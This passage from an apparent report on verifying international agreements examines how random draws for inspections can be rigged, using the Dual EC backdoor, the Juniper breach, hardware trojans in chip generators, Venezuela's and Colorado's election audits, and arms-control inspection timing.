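The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied both the algorithm and the points, although NIST's standard did not say so. Bernstein and colleagues reconstruct the history partly from emails and drafts that later became public. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST, who later co-wrote NIST's beacon format, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for "some random private key". Whoever held that private key could work out *d*. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected a more open way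 of generating *Q* and had kept him from discussing it in public.

Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a January 2005 patent application but did not draw attention to it. NIST published the standard in June 2006. Outside cryptographers had already shown that Dual EC's output was biased, and the generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. The obvious fix for the bias, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door.

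In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned a cryptography conference that whoever generated the points could predict the generator's output. NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. The standard let users generate their own points but advised against it, and NIST's certification program accepted only products that used the NSA's points.

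On 5 September 2013, several newspapers reported a secret NSA program to weaken cryptographic standards. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw Shumow and Ferguson found. NIST reopened the standard for comment that month and advised against using Dual EC. By then dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and RSA Security's BSAFE library used it by default. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE.

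NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. In a report that NIST commissioned, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists concluded that NIST had followed the NSA's wishes uncritically, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*.

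### Proof and inference about intent

Anyone who knows *d* can provably predict Dual EC's output, but this doesn't show that the NSA kept or used *d*. The value of *d* is still not publicly known.

The evidence of intent is circumstantial but extensive. Besides the reported memos, Johnson's email and the payment to RSA, Bernstein and colleagues point to a March 2007 revision of the standard. Under the original version, fresh input before each request often defeated the back door. The revision added an extra update of the state after each request, supposedly to protect past numbers if someone stole the state. This made the back door work again, although the attacker still had to guess any fresh input. A simpler change would have protected past numbers without helping the attacker.

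Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to use different points. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a certification rule that excluded different points. The NSA has apparently never commented on the rule.

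A verifier doesn't have to settle the question of intent. If its rival could know *d*, it can't rely on the generator.

### Tests on working software

Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested whether the back door works in practice against TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. At the start of a TLS connection, each computer sends some random values openly and uses others to make secret keys, so the back door lets an attacker predict the secret values from the public ones. The researchers didn't know the NSA's *d*, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with their own.

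| Software | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time with 16 processors |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 bits | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection recorded | 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, fresh input known | 16 bits | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL, exact microsecond unknown | 16 bits and up to a million clock readings | 83 minutes |

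OpenSSL's official version had a bug that stopped Dual EC from running, so the experiments used a repaired copy. OpenSSL was the only library that added fresh input at each request, using the time, a counter and an identification number. An attacker who knew the counter and the identification number could still complete the attack in under an hour and a half. If those were also unknown, the attack would take longer in proportion to the number of possibilities.

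Three hours would be no obstacle to a prover that has weeks between inspections. The experiments also contradict George's statement in his May 2014 talk that nobody had tried the attack with their own points and made it work. The researchers had posted their results in April.

The attack time depended mainly on how many random bits the software exposed. A proposed TLS extension, which an NSA employee co-wrote, would have lengthened the public random values and cut the attacker's work from about 2^31 steps to 2^15. The extension never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option. A verifier should therefore publish as little raw generator output as possible.

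### The intruder at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, adopted Dual EC in October 2008 for its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between distant offices. Juniper took two precautions. It used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, and it said it passed the output through another generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a reverse-engineering analysis of the devices' software, shows that the other generator never ran. The loop that should have run it counted up to 32, but another part of the program had already set the same counter to 32, so the loop was skipped. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual EC output when they opened a connection. The same software release had lengthened these public values from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough to recover the Dual EC state, since that takes about 26 bytes.

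In 2012, somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q*. The only other thing they had to change was the answer that a self-test expected. Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years, until it found the change and announced it on 17 December 2015. Anyone who knew the *d* for the new *Q* could have decrypted many of the connections. The researchers confirmed the method by installing their own *Q* on a device they had bought and decrypting three kinds of connection, each from a recording of that connection alone.

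Statistical tests could not have exposed the change, because the output looks equally random with either *Q* to anyone who doesn't know *d*. A laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the other generator never ran. Juniper first restored its old *Q*, although it has never explained how it generated that point. It promised to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

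According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government, which it didn't name, had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA. *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (The Star, 2021) says the breach may have exposed telecommunications companies and American military agencies to years of spying. A government that plants a back door in shared inspection equipment therefore risks somebody else using it.

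An intruder can replace a constant in a software update after a device is delivered, so checking the device on arrival is not enough. The verifier would have to compare the installed software with a trusted copy before each draw. That comparison would not have helped Juniper's customers, because the official copy was compromised.

### RDRAND and altered chips

RDRAND is an instruction that makes Intel and AMD processors return a random number from a circuit inside the chip. Users can't see how the circuit produced the number, whereas experts can read the code of a software generator. In Intel's design, a noisy circuit supplies unpredictable bits, and later stages scramble them with AES, a standard encryption method. Intel left out the usual test connections, which an attacker could also use, and relies on the chip's built-in self-tests.

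*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) describes how a dishonest factory could sabotage such a chip without adding any wires. Dopants are impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts electricity. Changing them in a few places makes a memory cell always hold the same value, regardless of what is written to it.

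The last stage of Intel's generator uses a 128-bit key *K* to encrypt a 128-bit value *c*:

output = AES_*K*(*c*)

The sabotage fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*, so only 2^*n* outputs are possible. Somebody who knows the fixed bits can list every possible output. To everyone else the output looks random, because AES gives unrelated results even for inputs that differ in only a few bits. With *n* = 32, the altered generator passed all the tests in NIST's standard suite. It could also pass the chip's self-test, which compares a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. Finding fixed bits that give the right checksum would take the saboteur about two billion tries, which is easy in a simulation.

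Becker and colleagues worked on a design derived from Intel's and did not alter or find fault with any chip that Intel sold.

Four billion possible outputs are far too few for an encryption key, because an attacker can try them all. They do less harm to a draw, because the prover has to know the sample before it commits in order to cheat. Four billion equally likely samples cover the log almost evenly, so the prover has no safe place to put false segments. One published draw also wouldn't reveal later ones, unlike with Dual EC, because the chip refreshes the *n* free bits from its noise source after every number when demand is low.

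If the verifier first sent a hash of its number, as Alice does in Blum's coin toss, and the whole number came from one output of the sabotaged chip, the prover could hash all four billion candidates within minutes and find the match. It could then choose its own number to get a sample that suited it. This is another reason for the verifier to generate its number after the prover's commitment and send it immediately.

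Becker and colleagues expected the change to escape inspection under a microscope. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope or an ion beam can tell the dopant types apart, although the chip it tested was made for the experiment. Examining a full processor this way would be slow and would destroy it. A verifier could buy a batch, roll dice to choose which processors to examine and destroy, and use the rest. This would be a spot check of the verifier's own equipment, and the same escape formula would apply.

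In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, an online discussion of the sabotage, Metzger (2013) called on chip companies to provide the noisy circuit's raw output. He was less worried about the engineers than about having to trust everyone in a long supply chain. Raw output would let users bypass an altered last stage, but a malicious chip could fake that output too.

### Faults without an attacker

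No deliberate back door in RDRAND is known, but processor generators have failed by accident. In 2019, RDRAND on some new AMD processors returned the same value every time until a firmware update fixed the fault.

In October 2025, AMD disclosed a fault in RDSEED, a related instruction that supplies starting values for other generators. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) explains that on Zen 5 processors, the instruction could return zero too often while reporting success. A local attacker might also have been able to influence the values. AMD found the fault in the 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not in the 64-bit form. It told users who couldn't install the fix yet to switch to the 64-bit form, hide the instruction from software, or treat zero as a failure and try again. TechSpot reported that AMD expected to finish releasing fixes by January 2026.

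A prover could exploit such a fault without causing it. Suppose the verifier's program uses one 32-bit value as its seed, and the generator wrongly returns zero 10% of the time. The prover calculates the sample that a zero seed would produce and puts its 50 false segments outside that sample. It escapes detection whenever the fault occurs and 4.6% of the time otherwise, or about 14% of the time overall. Counting zeros would reveal this fault, but tests of that kind can't detect a back door like the one in Dual EC.

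### Mixing sources that nobody fully trusts

The usual defense is to combine several generators, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them is. The Linux operating system used RDRAND as one source among several. In 2013, the developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, decided to stop passing RDRAND's output straight to programs and to feed it into their own generator instead.

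Mixing protects against a source that is predictable but can't react to the others. A malicious chip that can read the other values before supplying its own can steer the result, as a dishonest beacon can. Even if the computer hashes the values together, the chip can defeat the 60-segment check in only about 22 tries.

The saboteur could build a list of 50 segment numbers into the chip in advance and tell the prover to falsify only those, so the chip would need no later information about which segments were false. It would reject any value whose sample included a listed segment. Each sample would look fair on its own, and the verifier would have to compare many inspections to notice that some numbers never came up.

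As with public beacons, the remedy is to fix each source's output before that source has access to the others. The verifier could write down the chip's number, then roll dice, then combine the two. If the verifier entered the dice rolls before requesting the chip's number, a rigged chip could tailor its number to them. The verifier should also repeat the final hash on an unconnected computer, because a processor rigged to produce bad random numbers could falsify the hash too.

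Using separate devices from each side has a similar effect. Each state brings a generator that it built or bought itself, and the two exchange numbers as in a joint coin flip, so neither has to accept the other's equipment. The arrangement still fails if the prover has secretly compromised the verifier's device, because the prover can then predict the verifier's number and, before committing, choose its own to get the draw it wants. Each side should therefore combine several sources of randomness to produce its number, preferably not all from the same supplier.

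### Dice

Dice are the easiest source to keep free of hidden electronics. Three ten-sided dice give a number from 000 to 999, so 60 throws of all three select 60 segments from the 1,000-segment log without a computer. The remaining danger is a loaded die. Suppose the die for the first digit shows a 7 only 5% of the time instead of 10%, and the prover knows it. If the prover puts all 50 false segments between 700 and 799, its chance of escaping detection rises from 4.6% to about 22%.

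Using the dice only to make a seed is safer. Seventy-eight rolls of a fair ten-sided die give about 259 bits of randomness, and the loaded die would still give a seed that nobody could guess. A published program then turns the seed into a sample spread evenly over the log, even when the rolls are uneven. Anyone can check the sample by rerunning the program on the same seed, which isn't possible with a number from RDRAND.

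A verifier that rolls dice in private doesn't have to rely on its rival's hardware, but other treaty members must take its word that it rolled them at all. Colorado's election officials avoid this problem by rolling their dice in public.

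## Drawing ballot boxes for audit in Venezuela and Colorado

A public draw does not show where its random number came from. In August 2004, Venezuela's National Electoral Council drew ballot boxes live on television for an audit, and researchers were still arguing about the result eight years later.

On 15 August, Venezuelans had voted on whether to remove President Hugo Chávez. Most of them used electronic machines, which printed a paper receipt for each voter to check and put in a box. The council announced the next day that Chávez had won, with 57.8% for keeping him in the machine totals. The opposition suspected that the machines had reported false totals, in which case the receipts would not match them. The council was therefore under inspection while also running the draw.

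### How the council made the draw

In the audit on election night, officials counted only 78 of the 192 boxes they had planned to count, and the opposition attended just 28 of those counts, according to *In Search of the Black Swan* (Hausmann and Rigobon, 2011). International observers then asked for a second audit. Former US president Jimmy Carter, whose Carter Center was observing the vote with the Organization of American States, said the second audit would "remove any doubt", according to the broadcaster VOA.

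The Carter Center's *Audit of the Results of the Presidential Recall Referendum in Venezuela* (2004) gives the order of events:

1. On the afternoon of 18 August, observers went to the military garrisons where soldiers were guarding the boxes.
2. At 7 p.m., council staff ran a computer program that picked 150 of 8,141 polling stations, plus 50 reserves.
3. Observers in the garrisons received the list by phone and traveled with the boxes to a vault near Caracas.
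4. Counting teams compared the receipts with the totals that the machines had sent in. The differences came to about 0.1% of the national vote and favored neither side.

Hausmann and Rigobon say that 24 hours passed between the draw and the opening of the boxes. According to *The Carter Center Report on the last phase* (2004), posted on the blog Caracas Chronicles, the teams were at work on the morning of 19 August, about half a day after the draw. Some boxes were opened later, because the audit lasted until 20 August. The opposition stayed away, partly because the council had not brought all the boxes to one place before the draw.

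The auditors excluded any station whose box had a broken seal or a hole, so a cheater could have kept a station out of the audit by damaging its box. The 150 stations had 359 machines, but the teams checked only 334. Even if all 25 missing machines had reported false totals, the same rate nationwide would have affected about 590,000 votes, fewer than the about 670,000 that would have had to be switched to reverse the result.

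The origin of the seed is a more serious problem. The Carter Center's *Report on an Analysis of the Representativeness of the Second Audit Sample* explains that university professors wrote the program at the council's request. The program turned a seed of one to eight digits into a list of stations, and the same seed always gave the same list. Hausmann and Rigobon, who were not present, write that the council refused a program offered by the Carter Center and that a pro-government council member set the seed. The Carter Center's two reports on the audit do not identify who chose it.

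The timing of the commitment is also unclear. The council had already announced the national result, but it gave the Carter Center the totals for each machine on 18 August, the day of the draw, and the Center does not say at what hour.

### The argument for an untouched subset

Hausmann and Rigobon suggest how a fraud could have survived the audit. Someone on the council could have chosen the seed before the vote and worked out which stations it would select. The council could then have altered the results in, say, 3,000 of the 4,580 voting centers that used machines, and left them unaltered in the other 1,580, including all those due for audit. The receipts would have matched in every box the auditors opened.

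They looked for signs of this by comparing the votes with the signatures on the petition for the referendum. Signatures are an imperfect guide to how people later voted, but machine fraud could not have affected them. If the counts were honest at the audited centers but not at many others, the link between signatures and votes against Chávez should differ between the two groups.

Hausmann and Rigobon found that doubling the signatures predicted about 94% more votes against Chávez in centers outside the audit and about 109% more in audited ones. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 200 centers from those outside the audit and repeated the comparison. Fewer than 1% of these samples showed a gap as statistically strong in the same direction. They concluded that the audit sample was not random.

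The gap is odd, but it is weak evidence of the fraud they describe. Their equation uses logarithms, so removing the same share of votes in every altered center would change the constant term but not how steeply votes rise with signatures. The constant did not differ significantly between the two groups. The steeper rise would point to fraud only if the machines had removed a larger share of votes in centers with more signatures. The equation also included several other comparisons between the groups, which made it more likely that a striking difference would appear by chance.

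### What the replies could test

The Carter Center answered with three checks, and Hausmann and Rigobon objected to each.

| Carter Center's check | Result | Hausmann and Rigobon's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes against Chávez | 41.6% in the sample, 42.2% nationwide | A cheater could choose honest centers with the same average |
| Correlation between signatures and votes against Chávez | 0.989 in the sample, 0.988 nationwide | Cutting every center's votes by the same share leaves the correlation unchanged |
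| 1,020 runs of the program with different seeds | Every station came up between 14 and 40 times | One known seed is enough to predict the sample |

The first check rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which the 1,580 honest centers were chosen at random. The audit sample would then have shown the true vote, so if fraud had changed the outcome, most votes in the sample would have been against Chávez, but only 41.6% were. The cheater would have had to include enough pro-Chávez centers in the honest group to match the false national result. Hausmann and Rigobon describe how earlier voting data could make this possible, and they are also right that the correlation does not help rule it out.

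The program test shows that every station on the list could be drawn. Six of the 8,147 stations were missing from the list, too few to matter. The test is less convincing as evidence that the draws were random. With random samples, about 50 stations should have been drawn fewer than 14 times, and none were. The generator may have been crude, or the testers may have used seeds that followed a pattern. Neither explanation would show that the program protected particular stations.

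None of this shows whether anyone knew the seed before the vote, but the fraud would have been difficult to arrange. Choosing a convenient seed afterward would not have worked, because with 3,000 of the 4,580 centers altered, the chance that a random sample of 150 stations would miss them all is about 1 in 10^69, and the program accepted only about 100 million seeds. The cheater would have needed the seed, the list of stations and the right version of the program before 15 August. The council had used a version that picked individual machines on election day, and adapted it to pick stations for the second audit. The cheater would therefore have had to anticipate an audit that observers requested only after the vote.

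Other researchers disagreed about the referendum as a whole. Weisbrot, Rosnick and Tucker (2004), in *Black Swans, Conspiracy Theories, and the Quixotic Search for Fraud*, found no evidence of fraud in Hausmann and Rigobon's results, and their institute says that a panel of statisticians chosen by the Carter Center later agreed. The Carter Center also cited Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, whose simulations showed no anomalies indicating obvious fraud. Delfino and Salas (2012), in *Analysis of the 2004 Venezuela Referendum*, argued that the results should be re-examined. *Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum* (2012), an overview of a journal issue on the vote, lists four papers that found sufficient evidence of fraud, including Hausmann and Rigobon's, and one that found the information inconclusive.

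The audit is good evidence that the machines reported accurate totals, provided that nobody knew the sample in advance. Even an honest council could not prove that nobody did. Rerunning the program cannot show whether an official thought of the number on the evening of the draw or memorized it a month earlier. Statisticians can look for signs of cheating in the sample, but a single draw provides little evidence.

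### Colorado's dice

Colorado has carried out a risk-limiting audit after every statewide election since 2017. Officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records and keep drawing more until the chance of confirming a wrong result is below a set limit. For statewide contests, the limit is at most 5%. If the evidence remains too weak, they count all the ballots by hand. Boulder County (2026) notes that 63 of Colorado's 64 counties take part, and the other already counts its ballots by hand.

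The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the procedure. For the election of 4 November 2025, it ran as follows:

1. On 7 November, the secretary of state chose the contests to audit.
2. Counties finished counting on 14 November. By 2 p.m., each had to send the secretary two files and their hashes. One file, the ballot manifest, lists the batches of ballots and the container that holds each batch. The other contains the machine's reading of every ballot.
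3. On 17 November, a public meeting produced the seed with 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit. It was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).
4. Staff entered the seed into open-source software, which used SHA-256 to select individual ballots from the manifests. The secretary had to publish the list before midnight.
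5. In each county, people from different parties found the ballots, checked the seals on the containers and compared the votes with the machine's readings.

Anyone who has the manifests and the seed can repeat the selection. People at the meeting can also see that the seed did not exist before the dice were rolled, which Venezuela's council could not show. The council could have shown this by rolling a ten-sided die eight times, which would have covered every seed its program accepted. Where both sides trust the operator of a public beacon, a later pulse from the beacon could replace the dice.

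The rule does not cover who supplies or tests the dice. A few loaded dice would do little harm, but if all 20 were loaded to show known digits, the officials who supplied them would know the sample in advance.

### Why the files have to come first

Suppose a dishonest county official has changed the machine's readings of 5,000 ballots and can still edit the file after the dice roll. The published list shows which ballots the auditors will examine. The official corrects the readings of any altered ballots on the list, then makes the same false changes to the readings of ballots that are not on the list, so the totals stay the same. The auditors find no discrepancies, even though the dice were fair and the public watched the roll.

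Colorado prevents this by collecting the files and hashes three days before the roll. But Rule 25 does not require anyone to publish the hashes by then, so outsiders have to trust the secretary's office not to accept a replacement file later. Publishing each county's hashes before the meeting would remove most of that need for trust and take almost no effort.

The secretary can also change the schedule by order. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022) shows that the office held that year's dice roll at 10 a.m. on the tenth day after the election instead of the thirteenth. Under the current rule, counties have until 2 p.m. on the tenth day to send their files, so a 10 a.m. roll would come four hours too early. The 2022 order may have moved the counties' deadline too, and the notice alone does not show that any county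 sent its files late. An agreement between rival states should not let one official move the draw without moving the commitment deadline.

Colorado has also changed who rolls the dice. In March 2024, staff rolled them while the public watched online, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2024). Under the rule adopted that September, randomly chosen members of the public who attend roll the dice, and staff roll only if nobody comes. This makes it harder for an official to control the roll by sleight of hand.

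A draw that people can check does not persuade everyone. Boulder County reported "zero discrepancies" in its audit of the June 2026 primary, but The Colorado Sun (2026) found that some people still did not accept the state's safeguards. Colorado's advantage over Venezuela is that a critic who suspects a rigged sample can make a specific accusation that others can investigate, such as that a file was late or a die was loaded.

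Neither system can hash the paper, so once the list is public, the auditors depend on seals, guards and speed. In Venezuela, the cheater would have had to replace receipts from up to 150 stations while observers watched, starting the night of the draw. In Colorado, county officials keep the ballots until the auditors collect them. For the June 2026 primary, counties completed the audit on 15 July, two days after the dice roll, according to Yellow Scene Magazine's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026).

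## Notice periods and random selection in arms control treaties

Inspectors can't hash a missile, just as election officials can't hash a box of ballots, and a state can move its missiles after learning that inspectors are coming. Arms control treaties therefore specify how much warning the state gets, when it learns which site the inspectors have chosen, and how soon it must stop moving items at that site.

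The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, under agreements based on a model text, INFCIRC/153. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access.

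The INF timings below come from the inspection protocol in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, and the START I timings come from its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

| Agreement | Minimum notice before inspectors land | When the host learns the site | When movement must stop | When inspectors get access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
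| INF Treaty | 16 hours | 4–24 hours after landing | Within 1 hour of the naming time | Within 9 hours of the naming time |
| START I | 16 hours | 4–24 hours after landing | Within 1 hour of the naming time | Within 9 hours, or 24 for routine checks of road-mobile missile bases |
| New START | 32 hours | 4–24 hours after landing | Within 1 hour | Within about a day |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours | At least 12 hours before landing | No halt, but the host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of landing | Within 108 hours of landing |
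| INFCIRC/153, routine inspection | 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, usually a week elsewhere, none for some inspections | In the notice | No halt | When the notice ends |
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | In the notice | No halt | When the notice ends |

In the first inspections under the INF Treaty and START I, inspectors checked the initial declarations and could wait up to 48 hours after landing to name the site.

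### From naming the site to the freeze

Under START I, as many as 49 hours could pass between the minimum notice and the inspectors' arrival at a base. For the first 40 hours, the host knew only that they would visit some base. Once the team named the site, the host had an hour before the freeze. A state with an illegal missile at one of 50 sites would have had to hide it every time inspectors announced a visit, which could be 25 times a year for the two main kinds of inspection. Each move would have risked exposure to satellites.

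The advance notice still narrowed the list of possible sites because it named the airport of entry. Under the INF Treaty, a team inspecting American or Soviet territory had to land at the airport of entry closest to its target. The Soviet Union had two, Moscow and Irkutsk. If the notice named Irkutsk, the Soviet Union knew at least 20 hours ahead that the team would not first inspect a site closer to Moscow.

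Under both treaties, the hour also ran from the time the notice gave for naming the site, even if the team leader named it sooner. A leader who named it three hours early gave the host four hours to move things instead of one.

No inspector was at the site when the freeze began, and the team might not arrive for another eight hours. A state that had already hidden a missile might also break the freeze, which would give it nine hours to remove the missile. START I required the host to explain the absence of any declared missile when the team arrived, but this requirement did not cover undeclared missiles. Only a satellite or an informant was likely to detect the removal of an undeclared missile. The same weakness would affect physical inspections of data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that these inspections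 can often substitute for technical checks that are not yet ready.

### What a state could hide in the time

A truck carrying a road-mobile missile can leave as soon as its crew is ready, and at 40 km an hour it could be 40 km away when the freeze begins. For routine inspections, START I addressed this by requiring the host to return launchers on patrol to their restricted areas within 24 hours of the naming time, with exceptions for maintenance, relocation and circumstances beyond the host's control.

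A missile in a silo is harder to remove, because the crew has to open a heavy door and bring in lifting equipment. For warhead inspections, START I's freeze prohibited the host from opening any silo door that was closed when the freeze began. A satellite picture of a newly opened door would have been evidence of a violation, unless the host could show it was dealing with an emergency.

The chemical convention allows much more time. With the shortest permitted notice, a day can pass between the naming of the site and the first record of departing vehicles, and five days before inspectors get inside. A state could truck away its stocks in the first day and use the rest to drain and flush the production line. Removing every trace would be harder, because chemicals soak into seals, paint and concrete. Challenge inspections of a factory therefore depend more on sampling than on surprise. They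 would be weaker against a small laboratory, which a state could load into a few vans before the recording starts.

A state can remove nuclear material from a plant in minutes, but the plant's stock will then be short. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, and it aims to detect the loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further, it aims to detect a loss within a year. A week's notice doesn't give a state time to replace the missing material, but it could let the plant borrow material from another plant to hide the shortage. Inspecting both plants at the same time prevents this.

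Advance notice is more dangerous at an enrichment plant. An operator secretly producing highly enriched uranium could use the time to stop, restore the original piping, and show inspectors a plant that looks normal.

### How New START inspectors chose a missile

New START limited the number of warheads actually mounted on missiles, whereas START I assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. At a missile base, a New START warhead inspection ran as follows:

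1. The inspectors named the base, and the host froze movement there within an hour.
2. When the team arrived, the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile.
3. The team leader chose one missile.
4. The host opened it and put covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

The host had to state all the numbers before it knew which one the inspectors would check. A spot check of a training log follows the same order, with a hash in place of the written declaration. Under START I, by contrast, the arrival briefing covered only the launchers and missile types.

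Each side could conduct ten inspections of this kind a year, some of them at submarine or bomber bases. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, inspecting ten missiles chosen at random would miss all of the violations 35% of the time. Inspecting fifty over five years would miss them all about 0.5% of the time. The inspectors didn't have to choose at random, so they could also follow up a suspicion.

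The host declared the warheads on each missile only after it knew which base the inspectors would visit, so a state could still lie about its other bases and tell the truth about the one being inspected. The totals that the two sides exchanged every six months limited how far a state could adjust its figures.

Under START I's protocol, a host could also try to get a redraw by claiming that the chosen silo was empty, because the team leader then had to choose another. To discourage false claims, the protocol let the team inspect one of the silos that the host had called empty. If the team found a missile there, it could inspect that missile too without using another of its yearly inspections. But if the host had called four silos empty and lied about one, a single check would have exposed the lie only a quarter of the time.

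### The end of inspections under New START

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and the two sides extended it for five years in 2021. They carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty allowed them a combined 36 inspections a year, so they had used almost their entire allowance.

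On 8 August 2022, Russia notified the United States that it was temporarily exempting its facilities from inspection (Interfax, 2022). It cited a clause in the treaty's protocol that permitted this in exceptional cases. START I had a similar clause, but it covered only routine inspections of air bases. If a clause lets the inspected state exempt every site for as long as it likes, that state can choose whether to follow the rest of the inspection timetable.

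The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023, and President Vladimir Putin announced the following month that Russia was suspending its participation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) says the suspension only confirmed existing Russian policy. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, each side had gone almost six years without an inspection and had missed more than 100 that the treaty allowed.

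In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called for a new treaty when the old one expired. Neither statement restored inspections, so each side has had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a closed missile.

### Random inspections by the IAEA

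Paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to conduct some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". But the agency must take account of the plant's operating schedule and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods when it expects to inspect, so a state can cheat outside those periods.

Enrichment plants required a special arrangement because their owners wanted to protect their centrifuge designs. In 1983, the main countries with centrifuge technology outside the Soviet bloc agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors at a plant can ask without warning to enter the centrifuge halls, and the operator must admit them within two hours. They follow an agreed route, and the number of these visits each year is limited. Two hours is enough time to cover sensitive equipment but probably too short to undo the piping changes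 needed to make highly enriched uranium.

At some fuel factories, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections, which serve as the draw, together with an electronic "mailbox". The operator commits to its figures by regularly entering its stocks and shipments in this sealed computer record before it knows whether inspectors will come. It then has to keep each batch on site for an agreed time.

How long an operator must hold each batch after declaring it matters as much as whether inspections are a surprise. Suppose inspectors make 12 random visits a year. If each batch leaves on the day it is declared, inspectors have about a 3% chance of arriving in time to examine it, and an operator that falsifies ten batches over the year has about a 71% chance of escaping detection. If the operator must hold each batch for a week, inspectors have about a 23% chance of arriving in time to examine it,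 and the operator's chance of escaping detection falls to about 7%.

Operators object that they have to keep escorts ready at all hours, interrupt production and store batches they could have shipped. If an inspector needs a new visa for each trip, applying for it can also reveal the inspection in advance. The Additional Protocol therefore requires multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, and the two Cold War treaties required visas valid for at least 24 months.

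### The timing of an inspection as a game

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied the timing of surprise inspections in 1962. In the smallest version of his problem, an inspector can visit on only one of two days. The inspected state may cheat once, and it can see whether the inspector came on the first day. The state scores 1 if it cheats undetected, −1 if the inspector catches it, and 0 if it doesn't cheat. The inspector wants to keep the state's score as low as possible.

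| | State cheats on day 1 | State waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits on day 1 | −1 | 1, because it can cheat safely on day 2 |
| Inspector saves the visit for day 2 | 1 | 0, because cheating on day 2 would fail |

Let *p* be the probability that the inspector visits on day 1. Cheating on day 1 gives the state an average score of (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, and waiting gives it *p*. The inspector does best by making the two equal:

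1 − 2*p* = *p*, so *p* = 1/3

The state then averages 1/3, whatever it does. If the inspector tossed a fair coin instead, the state could wait and average 1/2. If the state knew the day in advance, it would score 1 every time.

The state has an advantage because it can see when the inspector has used the only visit. If it could not see this, a fair coin would reduce its average advantage to zero. START I allowed no more than two warhead inspections a year at any one base, so after the second, the base could not have another until the next year. *SciCheck* had the same problem when its prover could count the draws and tell that all ten had appeared.

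The game theorist Rudolf Avenhaus and his colleagues applied such models to nuclear safeguards, where it matters how long a diversion goes unnoticed. Suppose inspectors always check a plant's stock at the end of the year and can make one extra visit. If the state knows the visit will come at midyear, a diversion can go unnoticed for six months. With the best random timing, the average delay is at most 12/*e* months, or about 4.4, provided the state has to choose its starting date in advance. That is still long compared with the 7 to 10 days needed to turn plutonium metal into bomb components.

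### Why states insist on notice

Some notice is unavoidable when foreign inspectors fly into a country. Under the INF Treaty, the host had to approve a flight plan, meet the aircraft, examine the team's equipment and arrange transport and lodging. It also needed time to give a safety briefing, since inspectors at a site with rocket fuel could get hurt or cause an accident. These tasks explain why the host received some hours' notice before the team landed, but they don't require the host to know the inspection site that early.

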